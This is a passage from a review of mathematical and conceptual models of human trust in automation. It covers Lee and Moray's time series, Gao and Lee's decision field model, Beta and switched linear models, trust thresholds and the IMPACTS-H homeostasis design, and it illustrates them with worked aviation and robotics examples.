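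Even a validated questionnaire may not suit its purpose. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that existing surveys, developed for human teams or ordinary automation, may not capture what is particular to teams of people and autonomous agents. If a questionnaire is insensitive to some kinds of change, steady scores could mean either that trust was stable or that the questions missed a change. Yamani and colleagues' comparison of two scales showed that this can happen.

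Researchers can partly check trust ratings against behaviour. Hartzler tested a way for people to report trust in real time, and found that they behaved in ways that indicated high trust more often when they reported high trust. The Army aviators rated the automation only after each trial, and their ratings showed no link with how long they left it on. Some of this difference may be due to when people were asked, although the tasks also differed.

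An experimenter could directly measure how asking people about their trust affects it by giving everyone the same machine with the same faults and varying only how often they rate their trust. One group might answer after every trial, another after every tenth, and another only at the end. Frequent questions would be harmless if the final ratings and the use of the machine were the same in all three groups. Otherwise, the questions would have caused some of the rises and falls in trust seen in these experiments.

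## Equations for trust over time

Lee and See's loop does not specify how much of a person's earlier trust carries over to the next event or how much each event changes that trust. An equation for trust has to specify both. Researchers have proposed such equations since 1992, but they disagree about what counts as an event and about whether to predict trust, the use of the machine, or both.

### Lee and Moray's time series

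In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, operators ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe the analysis. Lee and Moray began with an ordinary regression that predicted trust from the plant's present performance and any present fault. It had no memory, so they went on to a time-series model, in which trust also depends on its own past:

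T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust after trial t, P is the plant's output divided by its input, and F is the occurrence of a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and A₂ should be negative. The φ terms determine how much the previous trial counts, and a(t) is random variation. The operator keeps a fraction φ₁ of the trust from the last trial and adjusts it for the plant's performance and faults on this trial and the one before.

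*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that a value of 0.5 for the inertia of trust fitted these data well. Suppose trust has settled at 8, a fault lowers it by 2 points, performance is otherwise unchanged and φ₃ is zero. If φ₁ is 0.5, trust regains half of the remaining loss with each good trial, so the ratings are 8, 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.75. If φ₁ is 0.9, they are 8, 6, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.5.

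The φ₃ term lets a fault's effect on trust fade at a different speed from other effects. If φ₃ equals −φ₁, the fault lowers trust for only one trial, even when trust normally changes slowly. The equation could therefore reproduce the slow growth and quick recovery of trust in the driving simulator, but lasting damage from early faults is harder to reproduce. For example, with φ₁ at 0.5 and φ₃ at zero, a fault's effect shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size within ten trials.

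John Lee's dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments with a simulated plant. In the first, faults affected trust over several trials, as the equation implies. In the second, a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers. These percentages describe use of the controllers, so they do not show how well the equation above predicts trust.

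Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation treats trust as a linear sum of these terms without explanation, and that it applies only where a researcher has comparable measures of performance and faults. A landing, for example, has no obvious ratio of output to input. The equation is still in use, however, and *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2025) applies it to an assembly task in which a robot hands objects to a person.

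### Gao and Lee's accumulating preference

Gao and Lee wanted a model with a firmer basis in psychology, so they started from decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) devised to explain choices under uncertainty. In this theory, a person choosing between two options shifts their attention from one possible outcome to another, and each comparison adds to or subtracts from a running preference. The person chooses once the preference crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory from a single choice to a series of choices, in which each decision to use the automation or not affects what the operator learns before choosing again.

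At each step, the operator first updates a belief, B, about the automation's capability, C. If the operator can see how the automation is doing, the belief moves towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)] / b₁

If the operator can't see this, the belief drifts back towards its initial value:

B(n) = B(n−1) + [B(0) − B(n−1)] / b₀

Trust then moves part of the way towards the belief:

T(n) = (1−s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + ε(n)

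A low b₁ means the display is transparent, s is how quickly trust follows belief, and ε is random variation from sources such as wandering attention. Self-confidence in manual control follows the same rule. Preference is trust minus self-confidence, and the operator changes mode when the difference is large enough.

For example, a pilot might switch off a faulty autopilot and believe that its capability is 0.4. The fault then clears and the true capability returns to 0.9. If the pilot can see what the autopilot would do, and b₁ is 2, the belief reaches 0.65 after one step and 0.84 after three. If the pilot can't see it, began with a belief of 0.9, and b₀ is 50, the belief reaches only 0.43 after three steps. The equations thus add rates to Lee and See's explanation of why distrust can outlast its cause. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators likewise returned sooner to automation they could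 observe while it was off. Gao and Lee suggest that this could be why trust recovered quickly in some studies and not in others, but they simulated the difference and did not test it on people.

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from an experiment by See in which 24 people ran a pasteurisation plant. Some heard sounds linked to the state of the plant and others heard meaningless noise, and faults affected either the automatic or the manual control first. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared how much time the simulated and real operators spent in automatic control. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in the four conditions, and the correlation between simulated and measured trust ranged from 0.73 to 0.90.

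However, Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for ones that fitted these same data, so the figures show how well the model describes these operators, not how well it would predict new ones. Their tests that changed one parameter at a time, in the condition with sound and the manual fault first, are more informative.

| Version of the model | Variance explained (percent) |
|---|---|
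| Chosen values | 79 |
| Perfectly transparent display (b₁ = 1) | 80 |
| No inertia in trust (s = 1) | 77 |
| Trust ignores actual capability (s = 0) | 38 |
| Barely informative display (b₁ = 100) | 35 |
| Strong initial bias towards automation | 29 |
| No threshold for changing mode | 6 |

The threshold matters most, because operators tended to stay in one mode for a whole trial. Removing the inertia of trust makes the model only 2 percentage points worse. That version still has some memory, because the belief also carries over from one step to the next, but the evidence that operators stick with a mode is much stronger than the evidence that their trust changes slowly.

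### Trust as a hidden variable

The two models described so far require a researcher to ask people about their trust or to know the machine's true capability. Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, 2015) treats trust as a hidden variable and infers it from the robot's performance and the person's behaviour, including interventions. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes OPTIMo as a dynamic Bayesian network, in which probabilities link trust at one moment to trust at the next and to things an observer can see. OPTIMo models each person separately and, like Lee and Moray's equation, updates trust by a linear rule.

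A version with only two levels of trust and invented numbers shows how a computer can infer a pilot's trust from the pilot's actions, without interrupting the pilot with a questionnaire. Before an approach, the estimated probability that the pilot has high trust is 0.7. Pilots with high trust take over from the autopilot on 10 percent of approaches, and pilots with low trust on 50 percent. If this pilot takes over, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of high trust to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.15), or 0.32. If the pilot lets the autopilot land, the probability rises to 0.81.

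Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, use a two-level model of this general kind. In their simulation, a robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person supervised. The robot could try on its own or ask for help, and the person could step in if the robot seemed about to fail. After each attempt, the probability b that trust is high changes as follows:

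b(t+1) = P(high | high) × b(t) + P(high | low) × [1 − b(t)]

The first probability is the chance that high trust stays high, and the second is the chance that low trust becomes high. Both depend on how the attempt went, whether obstacles made it difficult, and whether the robot asked for help. Most participants were more likely to step in when the model estimated that their trust was low, especially on difficult attempts. Asking for help on a difficult attempt could raise trust, an effect that a model with only success and failure as inputs could not have captured. In a second experiment, a robot that used the trust estimates to decide when to ask for help did better than one that ignored trust.

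The weakness of this approach is that the hidden variable may be something other than trust. Anything that makes people intervene more often, such as boredom or a wish to practise, lowers the model's estimate of their trust. Mangalindan and colleagues found that their estimates corresponded to participants' own ratings, which is some reassurance. But their model also treats every interruption as a bad experience of the robot, even though the robot might have succeeded without it. In the model, an interruption is therefore both evidence of low trust and a cause of lower trust. For the Army aviators, whose reported trust did not predict how long they used the automation, a model that inferred trust from use could have been seriously misleading.

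### The Beta model

Guo and Yang describe trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Roughly, α stands for the evidence in the machine's favour and β for the evidence against it. A success adds a fixed amount, wˢ, to α. A failure adds a different fixed amount, wᶠ, to β. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

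T = α / (α + β)

For example, let a person start with α at 8 and β at 2, with each success adding 1 and each failure adding 3.

| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Five successes | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| One failure | 13 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 20 further successes | 33 | 5 | 0.87 |

One failure more than cancels the five successes, and 19 further successes would not quite restore the earlier level. With a little algebra, the number of successes needed to make up for a failure is

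(wᶠ / wˢ) × T / (1 − T)

where T is trust just before the failure. In the example this is 3 × 6.5, or 19.5. If trust had been 0.50, three successes would have been enough, and if it had been 0.95, the person would have needed 57. The amount of earlier experience does not matter for this number, although it does matter for the size of the fall. Starting from 8 and 2, a failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.62. Starting from 80 and 20, it lowers trust only to 0.78. The person needs 12 successes to get back to 0.80 in both cases.

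Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce the three regularities from the previous section: continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation. It produces continuity because α and β carry over from one event to the next. For most participants, the fitted value of wᶠ was larger than that of wˢ, which makes failures count for more. But the model also produces a negativity bias when the two are equal. At a trust level of 0.80, a failure then lowers trust four times as much as a success raises it, because trust has more room to fall than to rise. So finding that failures change high trust more than successes do doesn't by itself show that people give failures extra weight.

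If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r wˢ / [r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ]

With the weights in the example, trust in a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time settles at 0.75. The trust of a person with a negativity bias would stay below the machine's actual success rate however long they used it. Whether this is poor calibration depends on what the rating means. Someone who answers 0.75 may know that the machine succeeds nine times in ten but also consider its failures serious.

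Because α and β are running totals, the model gives the same level of trust after nine successes and one failure, whatever their order. It therefore can't reproduce the lasting extra damage from early faults that some of the evidence shows.

It also poorly fits the quick recovery in the driving simulator. The drivers' average rating before the malfunction was 5.69 out of 7, which is 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single overtake to restore that level, a success would have to weigh about three and a half times as much as a failure. With that weighting, ordinary overtakes would have raised trust by far more than the observed tenth of a point.

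Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from the drone surveillance experiment by Yang and colleagues (2017). Thirty-nine participants each completed 100 trials with a threat detector that was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and rated their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang treated one participant at a time as new. They used the other 38 participants' parameter values as a first guess (a prior) for that person's values, then found the most probable values given the prior and some of the person's own ratings. In the main comparison, they fitted the model to the person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that.

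The typical error (root mean square error) of Guo and Yang's model was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Guo and Yang attribute the difference partly to stabilisation, since in the two older models the hundredth failure affects trust as much as the first, and partly to those models being able to produce values below 0 or above 1.

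But to compare the models on equal terms, Guo and Yang let all three use only the machine's record of success and failure. This left out the person's behaviour, one of OPTIMo's two main sources of evidence. The result is decent evidence that the Beta model makes better use of a performance record, but not that it would outperform OPTIMo as Xu and Dudek designed it. Guo and Yang also did not compare the models with simply repeating the person's last rating, which might have done well because most people's trust levelled off. Fresh ratings helped, with an error of 0.059 when people gave a rating every second trial and 0.085 when they gave one every 25 trials. Extending the initial run of ratings from five to 40 only reduced the error from 0.076 to 0.068.

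Guo and Yang sorted people into the types of trust trajectory in the previous section by their average trust and by how well this model predicted their trust. The model therefore fits the "Bayesian decision-makers" partly by definition.

### Different equations for good and bad performance

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, return to a linear equation but let its coefficients change with the machine's performance:

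T(k+1) = A × T(k) + B × P(k) + G × w

A is the share of trust that carries over, B is the effect of performance, P, and w is an influence from the environment. P is a recent success rate minus a long-run rate that stands for the person's expectations, so the same result can count as good for a poor machine and bad for an excellent one. The three coefficients have one set of values when performance is worse than expected and another when it is as good or better, which engineers call a switched linear model. Four further versions of the equation apply near 0 and 100 percent to keep trust within the scale.

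Fifty-one people supervised a simulated group of robots searching a 50-by-50-kilometre region for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or draw them together to detect survivors more reliably, and could do subtraction problems in a chat box for extra points. They reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each reported rise or fall moved the recorded level by 5 percentage points. If they had reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they answered. The robots likewise sent an update only when the share of survivors found had changed enough. This event-triggered sampling suits a busy supervisor, but a person who reports nothing might have stable trust or might have no time to report a change.

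Williams and colleagues fitted the equation to each person's first full session and tested it on the second. Adding trust from two steps back made little difference to the predictions, so one step of memory seems enough at this time scale.

They then grouped people by how fast their trust changed under good and bad performance. About 59 percent were "ambivalent", meaning their trust changed at similar speeds in both cases. Even so, B in this group was 24.2 for poor performance and 8.9 for good performance, so a shortfall moved trust nearly three times as far as an equally large surplus. About 33 percent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it. The other 8 percent, or roughly four people, were "optimistic" and showed the opposite pattern. In the pessimistic group, both values of B are slightly negative, so trust falls a little as performance improves within either range.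 This makes little psychological sense, and suggests that the coefficients describe the shape of the curves rather than how people respond.

A single equation for the whole population had the largest maximum error. The equations for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had smaller maximum errors than equations fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues think this is because people behaved differently in the second session, so an equation fitted too closely to one person's first session predicts their second badly. They may be right, but if each maximum is the error for the worst-predicted person in the group, as seems likely, the comparison favours small groups. The largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, whatever the equation. The comparison also doesn't include an equation without switching, so it doesn't show how much accounting for different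 responses to good and bad performance improves the predictions.

### The hysteresis proposal

In all these models, trust responds at least a little to every informative event. *Human Autonomy Teaming: Proposition of a New Model of Trust* (Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that trust shows hysteresis, meaning that it depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Iron shows hysteresis when it stays partly magnetised after the magnetic field around it weakens. In the paper's diagram, trust rises along one curve as experiences meet the person's expectations and falls along another, steeper curve as experiences disappoint them. Two people at the same point on the horizontal axis can therefore have different levels of trust, because one person's trust is rising and the other's is falling.

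The loop runs from mistrust at its lower end to calibrated trust, rather than maximum trust, at its upper end. The longer a person stays at either end, the more they resist change. After the first interactions, trust cannot return to its starting point.

The Beta model already has some of these features. The sum of α and β grows with every event, so trust becomes harder to change. Trust can also return to its initial level without α and β returning to their initial values. In the worked example, seven successes after the failure bring α to 20 and β to 5, which returns trust to 0.80. Another failure would then lower trust by 0.09, compared with 0.18 for a failure at the very start.

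The two models differ on whether trust resists the first few failures. Unrein and colleagues allow for trust to hold steady through early disappointments and fall only after several have accumulated. In the Beta model, every failure lowers trust, and a person with α at 80 and β at 20 would lose 0.023, 0.022 and 0.021 in trust over three failures in a row. An experimenter could test this by giving people a long run of successes and then a series of faults, with a trust rating after each one. A flat stretch followed by a steep fall would favour hysteresis, and a steady decline would favour the Beta model. The experimenter would need to look at each person's ratings separately, because averaging people whose trust drops at different points could produce a smooth decline.

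Unrein and colleagues offer no equation or data, so nobody can yet compare their model's errors with those of the other models. Hysteresis in reliance also does not imply hysteresis in trust. In Gao and Lee's model, operators stay in their current mode until their preference crosses a threshold, so at the same level of trust they can be using automatic control in one case and manual control in another. A researcher who measured trust by use of the automation would see a hysteresis loop even if trust itself had none.

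### Where the causes of trust enter the equations

Some of these works connect their equations to the causes listed in factor-based models. Gao and Lee attribute an operator's initial bias to predisposition, work experience and what other people have said about the automation. In John Lee's third experiment, the individual biases in the time-series model corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which is fairly direct evidence that disposition can act as a constant in an equation. Unrein and colleagues expect dispositional trust to change the first curves in their diagram.

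The fuller translation below is an interpretation and does not come from Guo and Yang, who use only success and failure as inputs.

| Factor | Possible place in the Beta model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The initial ratio of α to β, and the sizes of wˢ and wᶠ | One pilot starts with more trust, and another reacts more strongly to faults |
| Prior knowledge | The initial total of α and β | A pilot who has studied the autopilot starts at the same level but changes less |
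| Situation | A temporary addition to or subtraction from trust | A pilot trusts the autopilot less during a busy approach |
| Performance | The successes and failures | A smooth landing adds to α |
| Process | A different wᶠ for each kind of fault | A fault that the pilot can explain adds little to β |
| Purpose | A change to α or β without any flight | News that the manufacturer hid a fault adds a lot to β |

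The translation makes some factor-based explanations easier to test. Drivers who knew why their car might stop seemed to lose less trust when it did. Their knowledge could have given them a larger initial total of α + β or reduced the weight of that fault. A pilot with α at 80, β at 20 and a wᶠ of 3 falls from 0.80 to 0.78 after a failure. So does a pilot with α at 8, β at 2 and a wᶠ of 0.3. But if each success adds 1, the first pilot needs 12 successes to recover and the second needs only two. Researchers could therefore tell which explanation is better by tracking the recovery, but not by measuring the fall alone.

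Situational trust is the hardest kind to fit into these equations because it should disappear with the situation, but anything that enters an equation with memory tends to persist. In Lee and Moray's model, a distracting noise in the control room would count as part of a(t) and lower trust on that trial, and its effect would carry over to the next trial through φ₁ even if the noise had stopped. A better equation would keep the temporary part of trust separate from the part that carries over. Williams and colleagues include an environmental influence but held it constant throughout their study. Among these models, only Mangalindan and colleagues' includes task difficulty as a varying input.

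### Long use, new people and new tasks

Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability stays constant and each success or failure is immediately clear. The first assumption matters more the longer someone uses the machine. After 1,000 trials with 900 successes, the person in the worked example would have α at 908, β at 302 and a trust level of 0.75. If the machine then failed on ten of the next 20 trials, the predicted trust level would fall only to 0.73. A real pilot who saw ten bad landings in 20 would surely react more strongly. The equation would need to give old evidence less weight, as Lee and Moray's does, or include a way to detect that the machine has changed.

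The second assumption suits a threat detector better than an aircraft autopilot. A pilot who takes over at 200 feet never finds out whether the autopilot would have landed safely, and a landing can be safe but rough. Most of these equations also measure time in trials rather than days. The 100 trials in the drone experiment took about an hour, and Lee and Moray's equation treats the first trial of a new day like any other. Neither model describes how a pilot's trust in the autopilot might change over a month's leave.

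Tests on new people are also weak. Gao and Lee fitted and assessed their model on the same operators, and Williams and colleagues tested theirs on a second session with the same people. Guo and Yang came closest to predicting a new person's trust, but they still needed regular ratings from that person. None of the three tested the fitted values on a different task. Dekarske and colleagues' grid-search experiment suggests that the values could predict poorly there, since its time-series models lost most or all of their advantage when only the order of the searchers changed. A demanding test for the autopilot would be to fit an equation to data from pilots in a simulator and then use it, without refitting, to predict the trust ratings of other pilots in real flight.

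## Trust thresholds and trust homeostasis

An equation might predict that a pilot's trust in an autopilot will fall from 0.80 to 0.72 during an approach. To predict whether the pilot will then take over, a researcher also needs to know how much trust the pilot requires at that moment. If T(t) is trust at time t and θ(t) is the required level, called the trust threshold, the rule is:

leave the task to the machine while T(t) ≥ θ(t), and intervene when T(t) < θ(t)

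Wang and colleagues state this rule in words and describe a threshold that rises with risk, workload and the pilot's impatience. Trust and the threshold have to be on the same scale, here 0 to 1. Because the threshold can move, behaviour can change while trust stays the same. For example, a pilot whose trust is 0.80 throughout a flight might leave the autopilot on in cruise, where the threshold is 0.40, and take over on the approach, where it is 0.90.

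### Self-confidence and risk as thresholds

An early version of the rule comes from Lee and Moray (1994). Operators in their study ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could set each of three controllers to manual or automatic. In general, they used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and manual control when the opposite was true. The threshold here is the operator's self-confidence, so if something went wrong with the manual controls, an operator could switch to automatic control without trusting it any more than before.

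Lee and Moray modeled the cut-off as gradual, with the probability of automatic control rising as trust increases relative to self-confidence. Gao and Lee's later model adds a reluctance to switch between manual and automatic control. For example, a pilot whose self-confidence is 0.60 might change mode only when trust differs from it by more than 0.10. This pilot would turn the autopilot off when trust drops below 0.50 and back on when trust exceeds 0.70. Between those values, the pilot stays in the current mode, so the threshold for switching depends on which mode is in use.

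Other accounts compare trust with perceived risk. Under Mayer and colleagues' rule, a person takes a risk if trust exceeds it, so more risk calls for more trust. Wisniewski and colleagues use "perceived risk" more broadly, for every attitude that does not involve the machine, including how well the person expects to manage without it. In one of their examples, an accident blocks every lane of a motorway, and a driver who stays on it will almost certainly be late. In their terms, the driver faces a high risk, which is a reason to follow the navigation system.

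A higher risk therefore raises the threshold in one account and can lower it in the other. Wisniewski and colleagues' version is closer to Lee and Moray's, since a person with little self-confidence expects to do badly without the machine. They also show that two drivers with identical beliefs can decide differently. If the suggested route will probably save time but might cause a long delay, a driver who considers the most likely outcome may take it, while one who worries about the worst outcome keeps to the current route.

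### Whether danger lowers trust or raises the threshold

The factor-based models differ in how they relate risk to trust. Hoff and Bashir list risk among the situational influences on trust, so a gust at 300 feet could lower the pilot's trust. Lee and See treat perceived risk as a separate attitude that combines with trust to form an intention, so the same gust could raise the trust threshold without changing the pilot's trust.

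A simple calculation shows how danger might affect the threshold of a pilot who wants to keep the expected loss small. Let p be the pilot's estimate of the chance that the autopilot will do the task safely, which stands for trust here, and let q be the chance that the pilot would do it safely by hand. An accident costs L, and flying by hand costs c in effort. The expected loss from relying on the autopilot is (1 − p)L, and from flying by hand it is (1 − q)L + c. Relying is at least as good when p is no lower than

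θ = q − c / L

Suppose that q is 0.95 and c is 1. If the loss from a mishap while taxiing is 5, the threshold is 0.75. If the loss from an accident on landing is 100, the threshold is 0.94. Higher stakes raise the threshold even though the pilot thinks no worse of the autopilot, but they can never raise it above q. When the effort of flying by hand is negligible compared with the stakes, the rule becomes Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence.

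Danger can also lower the threshold. If a crosswind reduces the pilot's own chance of a safe landing from 0.95 to 0.85, the threshold for landing falls from 0.94 to 0.84. The crosswind may also reduce p, so whether the pilot should take over depends on whether the pilot or the automation copes worse with the wind.

Real pilots may require more trust than this calculation suggests, perhaps because they would mind an accident more if they had left the machine in charge. The calculation also treats the choice as final. In cruise, a pilot can leave the autopilot on, watch it and still take over later, which is a reason to require less trust there than close to the ground.

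Workload also has an ambiguous effect on the threshold. In the formula, a busy pilot has a higher c and therefore a lower threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues' crews associated higher workload with a higher threshold. These could both be right, since a pilot might leave the autopilot on to avoid the effort of flying by hand but switch it off if it needs constant watching.

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, complex driving tasks tended to change perceived risk quickly and trust more slowly, which is some evidence that danger affects both. If perceived risk sets the trust threshold, a driver's threshold might rise within seconds of entering a construction zone, and trust might fall only later. A designer would then need different remedies for takeovers caused by a higher threshold and those caused by lower trust. Evidence of the car's record in construction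 zones could restore trust, but a driver who already believes that record may still want a lower speed or more time to react.

### What an intervention reveals

Under the threshold rule, a takeover shows only that trust was below the threshold at that moment, not how far below it was or whether trust, the threshold, or both had changed. For example, a pilot might leave the autopilot on at 1,000 and 500 feet and take over at 200 feet. Each column below gives a hypothetical pair of curves for trust and the threshold that fits this behavior.

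| Height | Threshold rises (T, θ) | Trust falls (T, θ) | Both fall (T, θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.70 |
| 500 feet | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.65 |
| 200 feet | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.60 |

Infinitely many pairs of trust and threshold curves predict the same behaviour under this rule, because adding the same amount to both curves at any moment leaves the difference between them unchanged. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that no amount of this data can determine the quantities in the model. Recording that the pilot's hand was hovering over the switch helps a little, because it suggests that trust was only just above the threshold, but this is still only information about the difference.

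The rule can also become true by definition. If a pilot takes over to practise landing, a researcher can say that the wish to practise raised the threshold above the pilot's trust. Every takeover then fits the rule, and no observation could count against it.

*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, by Webb and Hunt (2026), roboticists at the University of Bristol, illustrates the difficulty. They point out that a situation can demand more trust even if a person's trust in a robot stays the same. But they also suggest using whether people delegate a task or do it themselves as a proxy for trust, and they list less delegation and more manual overrides as signs that trust has fallen. By their own account, these signs could also appear because the task had become more dangerous, even if trust had not changed.

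To separate the two curves, a researcher has to measure each without using the takeover. To measure trust, or at least the part that concerns performance, the researcher could ask the pilot before an approach to estimate the chance that the autopilot would land within set limits if left alone. To measure the threshold, the researcher could offer the pilot simulated autopilots with stated, tested success rates of 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent, and find the lowest rate at which the pilot leaves the autopilot on. The pilot should also estimate each autopilot's chance of success, in case he or she does not believe the stated rate.

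The researcher would repeat both measurements in calm air and in gusts. Gusts have lowered trust if they lower only the pilot's estimates, and have raised the threshold if they raise only the rate the pilot requires. Ratings of self-confidence, workload and perceived risk could help explain why the threshold moved. The two measurements should then predict takeovers on approaches the researcher has not yet seen. This prediction could fail, whereas curves drawn after seeing the takeovers can always be made to fit them.

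### The seven requirements of IMPACTS

If a machine could estimate its operator's trust during a mission, it could also try to correct that trust. IMPACTS-H is a design for such a system. It grew out of a list of requirements that *IMPACTS* (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021) set out for Canadian military research. The requirements' initials spell IMPACTS.

| Requirement | What the machine should do | Example |
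|---|---|---|
| Intention | Support the person's goals within legal and ethical limits | The autopilot abandons a landing when the pilot wants to go around |
| Measurability | Act in ways that people can observe and check | It displays its distance from the centreline |
| Performance | Work reliably and predictably | It lands within the same limits every time |
| Adaptivity | Adjust to changes in the person, the system and the surroundings | It holds back minor messages when the pilot is busy |
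| Communication | Exchange information in both directions | It confirms a change of heading |
| Transparency | Explain its reasoning at a suitable time and in suitable detail | It shows why it banked |
| Security | Stay safe from accidents and attacks | It rejects a false satellite signal |

An earlier list by Hou (2020), in *IMPACT*, had six requirements. It had predictability and agility where the later list has performance and adaptivity, and it omitted security. Both versions are factor-based models of the machine's side of trust. They list what a designer should build, but they don't include a threshold or cover how confident a particular pilot is.

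Hou and colleagues support the list with a decision aid they designed to meet it. The aid guides a drone crew through the ten steps before an attack. It tracks the two points at which the crew must request permission, estimates harm to civilians, and blocks the release of a weapon if the attack would break the rules in force. In November 2018 it was part of a larger system for controlling many uncrewed vehicles at Autonomous Warrior, a military exercise in Australia.

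Pongracic (2019) reports in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* that seven military experts assessed the larger system. They watched an experienced operator use it in six live trials, which involved smuggling, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base. They then operated it themselves in seven simulated trials, each of which lasted an hour and involved 35 tasks. Four of the seven named the decision aid among the system's top three strengths. One liked that the aid "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission".

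This is good evidence that the experts found the aid useful, but weak evidence for the seven requirements. Nobody compared the aid with a version that lacked some of them. The experts' trust questionnaire covered reliability, dependability, predictability, availability, resilience, safety and security, and only security shares its name with an IMPACTS requirement. The exercise was also too complex for the researchers to assess each technology separately on those measures.

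Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model "only indirectly" and that it needs further validation. A later paper by Hou in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* claims that the exercise validated the seven requirements, which is more than the original report supports.

### How IMPACTS-H corrects trust

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps a quantity such as its temperature within a healthy range. The IMPACTS homeostasis model (IMPACTS-H) applies this idea to the difference between a person's trust and the trust the machine deserves. Hou describes the steps for a soldier working with a robot. The numbers below are invented.

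The system first estimates the operator's trust. It calculates a value for dispositional trust before the mission, then adjusts it for the situation and for any difference between what the robot should have done and what it did. For example, a starting value of 0.75 might fall to 0.70 because the mission is difficult, then to 0.55 when the robot arrives late.

The system also estimates how much trust the robot deserves by correcting the operator's perception of the robot's trustworthiness with the robot's assessment of itself. For example, the operator may think the robot deserves 0.65, but the robot's own checks show that its only fault is a lost satellite signal. The system then raises the estimate to 0.80.

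A comparator then calculates the difference, which is −0.25. The system takes no action while the difference stays within a tolerance band. If the band extends 0.15 on either side of zero, −0.25 falls below it, so trust is too low and the comparator sends a repair request.

The system's adaptation engine works out why trust fell and chooses a response. In Hou's example, the robot apologises for being late and explains that without its satellite signal it had to navigate by a slower method. It offers to warn the operator earlier next time and suggests manual control until the signal returns. Hou rules out blaming others or denying the error, because both would be unethical.

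The target level of trust changes with the robot's condition. For example, a robot with a damaged sensor deserves less trust than it did before the damage. The process should therefore calibrate trust to the robot's current condition rather than hold it at a fixed level. Hou's example concerns lost trust, but the comparator should also react when trust is too high, such as by prompting a warning about the robot's limits.

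The estimate of deserved trust is the weakest part of the design, because it starts from the operator's perception. Suppose a robot can do no better than 0.60 and its self-assessment is accurate, but the operator perceives 0.80 and trusts it accordingly. If the system averages the perception and the self-assessment, it gets 0.70. The comparator then finds a difference of 0.10, which is inside the band, although the true difference is 0.20. Leaving out the operator's perception would solve this problem but make the system depend more on the robot's self-assessment. If a fault also affected the self-assessment, the system might try to reassure an operator who was right to be worried.

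The system also has to measure trust while the operator is busy. A real-time measure for soldiers and robots was still in development in 2022 (IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine), and Hou leaves evaluating a prototype to future simulations and field trials. If the system infers trust from the operator's interventions, it faces the identification problem and could mistake a higher threshold for a loss of trust, then try to repair trust that was never lost.

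Choosing a repair is also difficult. Webb and Hunt cite a review by Esterwood and Robert (2022) in which results for apologies, denials, explanations and promises were mixed and no method was clearly best. Apologies tended to work better soon after the error, and explanations worked less well after a severe error. Hou calls the choice of the best repair "highly deterministic", but the evidence to guide it is limited.

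### Two meanings of "threshold"

Hou also uses the word "thresholds" for the edges of the tolerance band, which are different from the trust threshold. The trust threshold, θ, is the level of trust a person requires before relying on the machine, so the test compares T with θ. The edges of the band mark how far trust can deviate from W, the trust the machine deserves, before the system acts, so the test compares T with W. The two are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues, for example, present IMPACTS-H as a model in which the distance between trust and a threshold influences how operators behave, and use it to plot the level of trust that crews required.

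Trust can pass either test and fail the other, as these invented cases show. The tolerance band is again 0.15 on either side.

| Situation | T | θ | W | What the pilot does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, pilot new to the autopilot | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 | Leaves it on | Tries to raise trust |
| Landing in gusts | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Takes over | Nothing |
| Landing with ice on a sensor | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Leaves it on | Tries to lower trust |

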